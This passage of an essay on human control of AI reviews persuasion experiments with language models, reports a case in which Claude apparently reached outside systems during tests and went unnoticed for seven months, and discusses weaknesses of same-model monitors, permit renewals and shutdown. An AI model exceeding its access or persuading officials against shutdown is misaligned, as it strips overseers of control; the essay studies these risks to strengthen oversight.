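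Experiments show that language models can change people's minds, though not by much in one conversation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

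In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

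A shift of a few points could decide a close referendum on an AI law. But the participants in these experiments were volunteers who had little at stake and heard only one side, whereas a real campaign has opponents, who could use AI too. None of the experiments tested whether a model could talk an official out of switching it off, and the models were weaker than those of late 2026. A record of good advice may influence an official more than persuasion does. An official whose AI adviser has been right for three years may stop checking its recommendations, which a two-month experiment can't measure.

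### People with AI tools

People facing an AI will have AI tools too, as Barak and Edelman point out, which these replies mostly leave out. Such tools can help people notice problems, which they must do before they can use any lever. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems during tests that a faulty setup had connected to the internet. The first search covered about 141,000 records and found three cases, but it missed a set of records. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth case in that set, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

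People could not have read 9.2 million records quickly enough to be useful, but the company was relying on a Claude model to report on Claude models. A monitor that shares the faults of the system it watches may miss the behaviour that matters, so it would be sensible to use another developer's model as well, and to have people plant known cases and check how many each monitor finds. The intrusion went unnoticed for seven months. It did little harm, but an AI trying to gain an advantage could do a great deal in that time.

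People can also change the rules so that they need less agreement to restrain an AI. Regular renewals once made the EU's freeze on Russia's reserves fragile, but they would strengthen control of AI. If a permit to run a powerful system expired unless several independent bodies renewed it, the system would be switched off when those bodies had doubts or couldn't agree, and those who wanted to keep it running would have to make their case. Institutions that depended on the system would press for automatic renewal, so the permits would have to be introduced before institutions came to depend on it. A ministry or hospital could also regularly work without its AI for a day, which would help keep the threat of non-renewal credible.

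How far human control of the rules offsets an AI's skill depends on where the AI runs and who needs it. If a single company runs it on its own computers and few people rely on it, the company can stop it in minutes, and the AI's skill within the rules may matter little. The military's copies of Claude are already harder to stop, because their maker can't shut them down and the military needed six months to replace them. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. Governments can still restrict the large computers that many copies would need, but they would have to find those computers first.
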